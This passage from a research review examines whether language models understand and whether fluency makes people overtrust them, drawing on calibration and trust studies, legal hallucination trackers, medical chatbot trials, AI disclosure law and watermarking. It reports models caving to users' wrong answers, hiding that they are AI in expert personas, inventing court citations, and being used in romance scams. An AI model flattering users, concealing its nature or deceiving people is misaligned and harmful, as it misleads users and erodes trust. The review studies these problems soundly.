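Step 4 depends on the assumption that a lack of understanding leads to practical failures. The evidence for this is weak if "understanding" means human-like understanding. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both lack a body and a childhood. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 54% of the same physics problems right with the same kinds of tools, and something both models lack can't explain why one fails so much more often.

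A lack of sensory experience could still limit what a language model can do. If so, models should fail mostly where text leaves out something that people learn through their senses, and their trouble with rhymes and syllables might be an example. That would matter to people who use models to write poetry, but it is much narrower than the general danger in step 4. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing models trained with and without recordings of speech. If the recordings removed the errors, the cause would be missing information about sound, which a machine could acquire without living a human life.

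Evidence about a model's mechanisms has a better record of predicting errors. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of a version of GPT-2 that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative. They found that actors' names influenced the classification before the model had fully processed the review. When they replaced a name with that of an actor who usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind, the classification often flipped, a weakness that the model's accuracy had not revealed.

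### Results that should change minds

People who cite failures such as the ABAB poem as proof that models understand nothing should be willing to change their minds after a fair retest. Researchers could invent concepts that no model had seen in training, then give the same definitions and tasks to the best models and to people. If people failed 10% of the tasks and models failed 20%, about 200 independent questions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the best models did as well as people across many subjects, failures like the ABAB poem would no longer support step 2.

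Anyone who thinks models understand a subject should change their mind if the best models, even with time to reason, kept defining its concepts correctly but misusing them far more often than people do. The same applies if researchers found that a model's answers on the subject came mostly from shortcuts, such as relying on the actors' names. Most of the detailed evidence about mechanisms comes from small or older models, so it shows that models can develop sound procedures but not how often those procedures determine a leading model's answers.

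A relevant test of Bender and Koller's argument would compare a model trained only on text with a similar one that had also learned from cameras and a robot's movements. If the second model handled new practical emergencies much better, and training the first on more text did not close the gap, that would be good evidence that contact with the world matters for competence. If the two did equally well, Bender and Koller could keep their definition of meaning, but they would have less reason to expect a machine without meaning to fail in an emergency like the bear attack in their thought experiment.

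## Does fluent language make people trust too much?

Step 3 of the argument is that people take fluency as a sign of understanding, as in the ELIZA effect. Step 4 is that they therefore trust models where the models fail. Experiments show that people are often too sure of a model's answers, but the evidence that they trust a model because it seems to have a mind is much weaker.

Trust is excessive only in comparison with how reliable the model is. The simplest way to compare the two is

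calibration gap = users' average confidence in the answers − share of the answers that are right.

If users are 80% confident on average in answers that are right 60% of the time, the gap is 20 points. A negative gap means they trust the model too little.

People can have no calibration gap and still be bad at judging answers. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer has a gap of zero in this example, but she can't tell which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who is guessing would score 50% on average.

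### Judging answers by their explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matched how often the answers were right, and how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, read 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had to judge mainly by the text.

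The researchers grouped these estimates by confidence, measured how far each group's average confidence was from its share of right answers, and averaged the distances. This calibration error counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, so it is never smaller than the calibration gap.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's internal probabilities | 10 | 15 | 14 |
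| People, ordinary explanations | 26 | 29 | 17 |
| People, wording matched to model's confidence | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's internal probabilities | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| People, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| People, wording matched to model's confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, separated right from wrong answers much better. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, participants' calibration error came mainly from overconfidence.

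The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. The researchers selected questions on which the model's internal confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, so hard questions were more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected its usual performance would have seemed overconfident by 22 points. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored 51% on the full set of exam questions and 50% on the selected questions.

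For some participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at spotting errors. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

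The rows for matched wording come from a simulation in which the researchers kept only the estimates from cases where the model happened to sound about as sure as its internal probability warranted. People were better at judging these answers, although the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" partly to get good scores on the same data. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one.

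Seeing a model's answer can also make people too sure of their own. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer, with 1,161 participants in the main sample. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but their confidence rose from 67% to 78%, so their overconfidence, the gap between the two, grew from about 4 points to 9. In a group that also saw how confident the model was, overconfidence grew from 6 points to about 15. Both groups did become more accurate, which is a reason to use the model if only the number of right answers matters. But people also became less likely to doubt themselves, so they may leave more mistakes unchecked.

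*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found something similar when people checked factual claims. Those without help had low confidence, but those who read a model's explanation or retrieved passages were more than 60% confident on average even when their judgment was wrong. The retrieved passages produced more confidence than the model's fluent explanations did.

All of these results depend on how accurate the model is. If people stay 80% confident while a model improves from 60% to 95% accuracy, they go from overestimating its accuracy by 20 points to underestimating it by 15. People may therefore trust the best models of 2026 too little on average, at least on ordinary factual questions. It would still be a problem if they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, because they wouldn't know which 5% to check.

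### Does an apparent mind earn trust?

According to step 3, people who talk with a fluent machine will credit it with understanding. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 90% rated it as at least somewhat intelligent and 75% as at least somewhat conscious. When asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. These results fit step 3, but the study didn't include a less fluent chatbot for comparison, so it doesn't show that fluency caused the ratings. People may also be partly right to call GPT-4o intelligent, if intelligence means the ability to do many cognitive tasks.

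Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people who credit a model with a mind follow its advice more. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering, each participant saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers.

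In a separate task, participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups, intelligence (such as reasoning, memory and planning) and experience (such as happiness, fear and guilt). On a scale from 1 to 100, the averages were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by roughly three percentage points for every ten extra points of rated intelligence. Those who rated it as having more capacity for experience switched somewhat less. Ratings of consciousness correlated at −0.10 with switching, and the data were strong evidence against a positive link.

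This result is evidence against the idea that people follow a machine's advice because they think it can feel. It supports a narrower link, between apparent intelligence and trust. But the study is correlational, so people might have rated ChatGPT as intelligent because they already trusted it. Colombatto and colleagues also point out that a machine's apparent feelings may matter more for advice about a marriage than for facts about populations.

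Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice. A survey alone would have suggested that people rely on a machine more because it seems conscious.

The advice in this experiment was only the name of a country, with no fluent explanation to persuade participants. They still followed it more than half the time, presumably because of what they already believed about ChatGPT. Those beliefs may have come partly from earlier fluent conversations with it or from its track record, but the experiment can't separate the two.

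### Human-like style and competence

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested for causation by randomly assigning 2,400 people in six countries to four versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex, wrote informally with emojis, varied its speed, expressed warmth and asked personal follow-up questions. The least human-like one had a robot symbol and a neutral, factual manner.

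People rated the most human-like version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. They then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a trust game with real stakes. The amounts they entrusted to the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. People did write more to the human-like version.

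The human-like style also didn't change ratings of competence and intelligence, which may be why it didn't affect trust. However, participants were chatting about harmless subjects, and entrusting points to a partner is different from believing what it says about medicine. All four versions were fluent, so the experiment tested the effect of human-like manners rather than fluency.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied a chatbot's competence and warmth separately. They had 115 people from the Los Angeles area, with an average age of about 21, discuss biology, American history, healthy living or relationships with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For one group, the chatbot's instructions set its competence and warmth at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other group, the instructions set two kinds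 of empathy (recognising the user's feelings and sharing them).

A chatbot's competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while its warmth raised trust by 0.6. Recognising the user's feelings added 0.5, but appearing to share them made no difference. Warmth raised human-likeness by 1.3 points, and competence had no clear effect on it. People could therefore find a chatbot more human without trusting it much more, and vice versa.

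About 2.0 of the 2.3 points for competence came from the step between the minimal and medium levels. A chatbot told to be barely competent probably gives poor answers, so much of this effect may come from people sensibly distrusting them. The result still suggests that a system gains a lot of trust by not being obviously bad, and only a little more by being impressive. Most current chatbots are already good enough in ordinary conversation not to seem obviously bad.

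### Confident wording

The largest effects come from how sure an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after the neutral "I would answer it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

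These figures exaggerate what a few words would do in an ordinary conversation. Steyvers and colleagues note that the experiment used a simulated trivia task without real model outputs, so people had little to judge by except the phrase. In their own experiments, which used real explanations, confidence also rose steadily from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure".

Paying attention to confident wording is reasonable if speakers choose their words honestly, but models often sound sure when they are wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Columbia Journalism Review test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies. Even an honest hedge may not convey much, since people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

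When people trust a model too much, the fault lies partly in its language and partly in its readers. Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that confident speakers lose credibility once others prove them wrong, while people who hedge keep more of theirs. But a reader who never learns that a model was wrong has no reason to trust it less.

### References, conversation and the word "I"

References can make people trust an answer more even if they don't read them. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), earlier experiments found that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or made up. Their trust usually drops if they check the references and find them wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers.

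Conversational presentation can also make information seem more credible, as Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) found in two preregistered experiments, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Participants judged information, some of it partly wrong, that supposedly came from a text chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia.

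*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* compared the same health texts in different formats. People found false texts more credible when they were presented as a conversation with a language model than as an online article. But they found discussion forums, where the writers are human, the most credible format overall. This suggests that conversation in general makes the texts more credible, rather than anything special about machines. People found true information more credible than false information in every format, so they weren't judging by presentation alone.

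The evidence on first-person speech is less direct. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design, reports that the word "I" and emotional language make a model seem more credible and less risky, but it treats the two together, so it doesn't show the effect of "I" alone. It also reports that people react more angrily when a human-like system fails, because they expected more of it. But Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were slower to lose trust in human-like agents that made errors. People may get angrier at a system and still keep using it, though nobody seems to have tested this with current chatbots.

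### Agreement with the user

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable.

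On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one by 0.52 points for trust, 0.78 for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction. They trusted the two agreeable versions no more than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of test questions.

In a separate automated test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly agreeable one 9%. So people had put less trust in the version that was better at keeping to a correct answer. But they had discussed matters of opinion and never saw this test, so the result doesn't show that they preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, and a model that disagreed more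 warmly might have lost less trust.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied tone and agreement separately, with 224 participants. Agreement raised trust when the model's tone was neutral, because people saw the agreement as authentic. Compliments could also raise trust by making the model seem more like a social presence, but the effects of compliments and agreement depended on each other. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated replies that took their side 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't. They also trusted the agreeable model's ability and morality more.

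When a model agrees with a user, she may feel that she is right and trust the model because it has apparently reached the same conclusion, even if it doesn't seem to understand the subject. If so, agreement can lead to misplaced trust without step 3, and an openly mechanical system could have the same effect.

### Acting on errors

Confidence ratings don't show whether people act on wrong answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in the replies of a chatbot based on GPT-4. They asked 77 participants from two universities to use the chatbot to solve a survival quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They then checked how far the errors affected the work participants handed in, and compared this with the participants' clicks, scrolling and typing.

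Participants who carried over fewer of the chatbot's errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit text after pasting it. Those who carried over more tended to skip this reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Some of them doubted a false statement but accepted it after asking the same chatbot that had produced it.

Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made the tasks hard to finish without it. Participants may therefore have copied answers more because they were short of time than because they trusted them. The study describes overreliance, but it doesn't show that fluency causes it, because it had no comparison with a less fluent chatbot.

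### Warnings in health searches

If people trust a model because they don't know its limits, telling them should help. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 500 participants. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others read cards about the risks of language models, either in general or for health. Some also read explanations of why these risks arise. Everyone then looked at the same five prepared chats about topics such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

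The cards reduced trust in language models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted the models more than the average person who read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. The effect was larger among people who knew less about AI. Without the cards, these people also trusted the models most.

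But the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a model. Participants who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those less inclined to think analytically lost some. People still preferred language models to ordinary web searches for emotional companionship.

Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, not whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Lowering trust is an improvement only if trust was too high before. If a user is 80% confident in every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time, a warning that lowers her confidence to 65% makes her underconfident by 15 points and doesn't help her find the errors.

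Warnings about particular answers could in principle do better, but their design matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking it on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but no better at finding errors. Showing it for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking it on the relations between parts of an answer led people to open fewer links and make fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

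### People who discount a machine's advice

Not everyone trusts AI too readily. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed about 2,300 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed that AI had helped to produce it, so its fluency did not cancel the effect of the label.

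The population quiz also contains some evidence of distrust. Participants rejected what they thought was ChatGPT's advice in 42% of disagreements. The advice actually came from earlier participants. The real ChatGPT would probably have done much better than them, so anyone who believed the cover story had good reason to switch more often. Because the advice was no better than participants' own answers, switching left their average accuracy unchanged at about 63%.

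People can also overreact to a machine's mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described experiments in which people who had seen a forecasting program make errors often chose a human forecaster instead, even though the human did worse. They called this algorithm aversion. It is the opposite of the behaviour in step 4 and seems to depend on people seeing the errors.

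Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment did not become more cautious during the task. They took conflicting advice 57% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, and those who received worse advice were no less willing to follow it. But they had little chance to learn, because there were only 40 questions and they had no way to identify the errors. Their feedback showed whether they had remembered ChatGPT's last choice, not whether that choice was right.

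Human-like design also affected trust differently across countries in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment. It raised self-reported trust among Brazilians, but some human-like features lowered it among Japanese participants. Each group within a country had only about 100 people, so these differences need a larger test. They suggest that an average effect of zero could hide increases for some users and decreases for others.

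### Is apparent understanding the cause?

The rating experiments used different scales, but dividing each effect by the range of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Change in the chatbot | Effect on rated trust | Share of the scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal to maximal competence | +2.3 on a 7-point scale | 39% | Kadambi and colleagues |
| "Objective" to ordinary manner | +0.52 on a 5-point scale | 13% | Naveed and Fain |
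| Minimal to maximal warmth | +0.6 on a 7-point scale | 10% | Kadambi and colleagues |
| Recognising the user's feelings | +0.5 on a 7-point scale | 8% | Kadambi and colleagues |
| Sharing the user's feelings | No clear effect | – | Kadambi and colleagues |

Confident wording is probably one of the strongest influences on trust, since it changed reliance by as much as 92 percentage points when people had little other information. Longer answers also raise people's confidence, but by less. On average, human-like design did not change the amounts people entrusted to a chatbot.

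Apparent competence is therefore the most likely general cause of trust. It is close to functional understanding, since a system that seems able to use concepts correctly seems competent. Signs of human-like understanding, such as apparent feelings or consciousness, raise trust much less and sometimes not at all. This makes step 3 more plausible if "understanding" means competence, and less plausible if it means having an inner life. But confident wording, agreement and references may each raise trust in other ways, and most of these experiments didn't measure whether those features made the model seem to understand more.

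None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency. Researchers could give one group a mixture of a model's right and wrong answers in polished English, and give another group the same answers in clumsy but clear English. They would need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If people accepted more errors in the polished answers, fluency would be the cause. To test whether this happened because the system seemed to understand, the researchers could show everyone its true accuracy record and also show half of each group convincing evidence that it understands nothing. If both halves relied equally on the polished answers, it would mean that people can trust a machine too much without believing that it understands.

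## What harm has followed, and which safeguards help

Lawyers and patients can lose a good deal by believing a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas participants in laboratory experiments on trust risk little. Courts and medical researchers have begun to record what happens when lawyers and patients rely on chatbots. These users know they are using a machine, and they are harmed when they act on its fluent mistakes. A different harm arises when people mistake a machine for a person. A safeguard against one of these harms may do nothing to prevent the other.

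### Invented court cases

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Case citations, like birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to infer the right answer.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such errors. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

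The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He logged 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

Some of this may only reflect delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 944 of its cases date from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted only 712 at the end of December 2025, so more than 200 older cases must have been added later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

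Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". US state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year. But he counts only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so he misses any invented case that nobody noticed.

In April 2026, a senior Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written reasons referred three times to an invented 2024 decision, *R v J*. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered that *R v J* did not exist after the CPS sent them the reasons in October.

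The prosecutor then said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 decision of the House of Lords. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles in her reasons did not come from that case either. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome. Several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others.

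The court did not say where the nonexistent case *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), The Guardian understands that it came from an AI response to an internet search. In July, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

The immediate cause of this harm is that people didn't check the citations. Even lawyers who understand the law very well can't remember every citation, so they look them up. A search for *R v J* in April would have revealed the problem in minutes, but two prosecutors approved reasons that relied on the case. Better understanding might have helped if it had included responding "I don't know" when appropriate, though a model could also avoid the error by copying citations from a reliable database without understanding them.

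Giving a language model access to a database does not eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The study counted both invented cases and false statements about real cases as hallucinations.

Other errors are harder to find. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a later court had set aside. The cases cited in these briefs are real, so looking them up doesn't expose the errors. Charlotin's numbers could therefore be falling while the number of bad arguments, which nobody is counting, holds steady or rises. Judging whether a concession hurts the client also requires understanding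 the case, so a lack of functional understanding is a more plausible cause here.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In February 2026, researchers led by the University of Oxford published a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Nearly 1,300 volunteers imagined themselves in one of these scenarios and had to say what was wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while others used whatever they liked, usually a search engine.

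Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave medical scenarios directly to language models, the models identified the condition about 95% of the time and recommended the right action about 56% of the time. Volunteers who used the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. Volunteers who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) says that people who used chatbots made no better decisions than people who didn't.

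The models had the same medical knowledge in both conditions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the fall from 95% to 35%. Communication failed in both directions. Volunteers left out details because they didn't know which ones mattered, and they had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones in the replies. Sometimes they ignored a correct diagnosis, which shows too little trust, whereas step 4 predicts too much.

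The models also made mistakes. Two volunteers told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal. A doctor would have asked whether the pain came on suddenly, and a severe headache with a stiff neck is a reason for concern even if the patient doesn't mention that.

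A study from Google suggests that models can often ask the right medical questions but don't do so by default. Knowing which questions to ask is part of understanding medicine, so poor communication might otherwise be taken for a lack of understanding. The study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), had 13,917 users of the Fitbit app discuss their own symptoms with a model. In one version the user led the conversation, and in four others the model was instructed to interview the user before offering a diagnosis.

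The study counted a model as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis the user later reported getting from a clinician. Accuracy was on average 28% higher in the versions that interviewed the user. It made little difference whether the model followed a doctor's standard list of questions or chose its own. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the model, although they could not ask questions themselves.

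These results show that a model can get more useful information out of people, but not that people will make better decisions afterwards. Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, and a patient can still pick the wrong item from a list of five. The Oxford trial instead scored what the volunteers concluded.

The Oxford trial used models from late 2024 and healthy volunteers with imaginary symptoms, so it doesn't measure how many patients chatbots have harmed. Nobody seems to have a good count. Science News reports that ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day. If one answer in 10,000 gave dangerous advice, that would be more than 4,000 dangerous answers a day. The net harm also depends on what those people would have done without ChatGPT.

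### Counterfeit people

In his last years, Dennett warned of a different danger. He wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that AI allowed anybody to make "counterfeit people" who could pass for real online, and called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". In the Tufts Now interview *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, he said he thought they could get out of hand because software copies itself accurately and changes quickly, which is all that evolution needs. The fakes that spread best may be like rats and bedbugs, which live off people though nobody bred them. Once fakes are common, people can't tell whose testimony to believe, an ability Dennett thought civilisation depends on.

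A machine can pose this danger even if it understands what it says. A counterfeit person that understood its victim's loneliness would do more damage than one that only produced soothing phrases. Step 1 is enough to create the danger if someone has a motive to deceive. Evidence that models understand a great deal therefore makes Dennett's second warning more serious, even though it weakens the argument about clueless machines.

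The best evidence of harm so far comes from fraud, which was already a large business before language models could hold a conversation. The US Federal Trade Commission received nearly 70,000 reports of romance scams in 2022, with losses of $1.3 billion, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. We therefore can't attribute later losses from such scams to AI without asking what it added.

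In "Love, Lies, and Language Models" (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting, in which a criminal builds an intimate friendship by text over weeks and then suggests a fraudulent investment. From interviews with 145 insiders, they estimated that 87% of the work in these operations consists of routine conversation that a model could take over. They also had volunteers chat for a week with a human operator and a language model without knowing which was which. The volunteers trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human.

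The experiment was small, and complying with a researcher's harmless request is very different from handing over one's savings. But the model went undetected for a week, much longer than the 15 minutes of the longest Turing test described earlier. Even if it had only matched the human operator, it could have talked to thousands of people at once for very little money.

There is less evidence for Dennett's larger claim that counterfeit people will destroy trust in general. In "AI-Mediated Communication" (2019), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. People who believed AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as people who believed humans had. But people who thought they were seeing a mixture distrusted the hosts whose profiles they suspected AI had written.

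This supports part of what Dennett feared, because the suspicion came from the mixture of human and machine writing. Suspicion also falls on the wrong people, since judges often mistake real people for machines. An honest host with a stilted style would lose bookings to a fluent fraudster. It is unclear whether this will grow into a general collapse of trust. Most people have received fraudulent e-mail for decades and still use e-mail, but they ignore unknown senders and rely on filters, banks and known contacts. The harm has fallen mainly on honest strangers, who find it harder to get a reply.

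### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Mandatory disclosure is meant to prevent step 1 by telling people when they are dealing with a machine, so that they don't need to be good at spotting one.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains that companies must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, for example in customer service, unless it is obvious. The systems must also mark the text, images, audio and video they generate in a form that software can detect.

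An amendment that came into force on 27 July delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, which caused some confusion about Article 50. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the amendment did not change the substance of Article 50's transparency duties. The amendment did give companies with systems on the market before August more time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, and nobody has to mark content from before August.

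Since 2019, a narrower California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A second law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. If a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it isn't. The operator must also give a reminder at least every three hours to users it knows are minors.

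Whether a model discloses that it is an AI depends heavily on its instructions. In "Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs" (2025), Alex Diep assigned professional roles to 16 open models and asked where their expertise came from. When first asked, models in the financial adviser role disclosed that they were AI 30.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% in the neurosurgeon role. Overall disclosure rates ranged from 2.8% to 73.6% across models, and larger models didn't reliably disclose more often.

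A website can label its chatbot as a machine, but the label doesn't carry over when someone uses the same model on another site. Anna Gausen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat disclosure as part of the model's behaviour. If a developer trained a model to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is a machine, that would protect people on every site that used it. But anyone with an open model can train it to stop doing this.

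When companies do disclose that a chatbot is a machine, people behave differently. "Machines vs. Humans" (2019), by Xueming Luo and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as skilled employees did. When it identified itself at the start of the call, sales fell by about 80%. Customers who knew it was a machine thought it less knowledgeable than other customers did.

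This result counts both for and against disclosure. Customers were entitled to refuse to buy from a machine. But if disclosure makes people discount good advice as much as bad, it doesn't help them judge which advice to trust. Companies also have a strong reason to make the notice as easy to miss as the law allows.

One way to mark machine-written text is to have the program that picks each token secretly divide the vocabulary in half, with a new division at every step, and slightly favour one half. Ordinary text uses favoured tokens about 50% of the time. If marked text uses them 75% of the time, a passage of 64 tokens, or about 50 words, would contain about 48 of them instead of 32, and a detector that knows the secret could count them. Fewer than one unmarked passage of that length in 20,000 would contain that many by chance.

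But if someone rewrites the passage and the share drops to 55%, the detector would need about 1,600 tokens for similarly strong evidence, much more than a few chat messages contain. A fraudster can also use a model that leaves no marks. Detectors that look for statistical patterns typical of language models don't need the author's cooperation, but their accuracy varies a great deal. In Hager and colleagues' comparison, DetectGPT, an open-source detector, picked the human chat only 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

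These measures do little about fluent errors. The lawyers in Manhattan already knew they were using ChatGPT, as did the volunteers in the Oxford trial. Disclosure also won't stop romance scammers, who are already breaking more serious laws. It is most useful against businesses that would pass off software as staff if it were legal.

### Uncertainty and plainer design

Wording that shows how confident a model is could keep step 4 from holding, because it would warn people where the model is likely to fail. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation gives this idea some support: people were noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

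In legal work, a warning that citations may be invented would help little if it were the same for every citation. Suppose that each citation a model gives has a 98% chance of being real and is accurately labeled with that figure. A brief with 30 citations would still have a 45% chance of containing at least one invented case (1 − 0.98³⁰), and the lawyer would not know which. She would have to look up all 30, as she should have done anyway. A warning that varied between citations would be useful because she could check the doubtful ones first when time is short.

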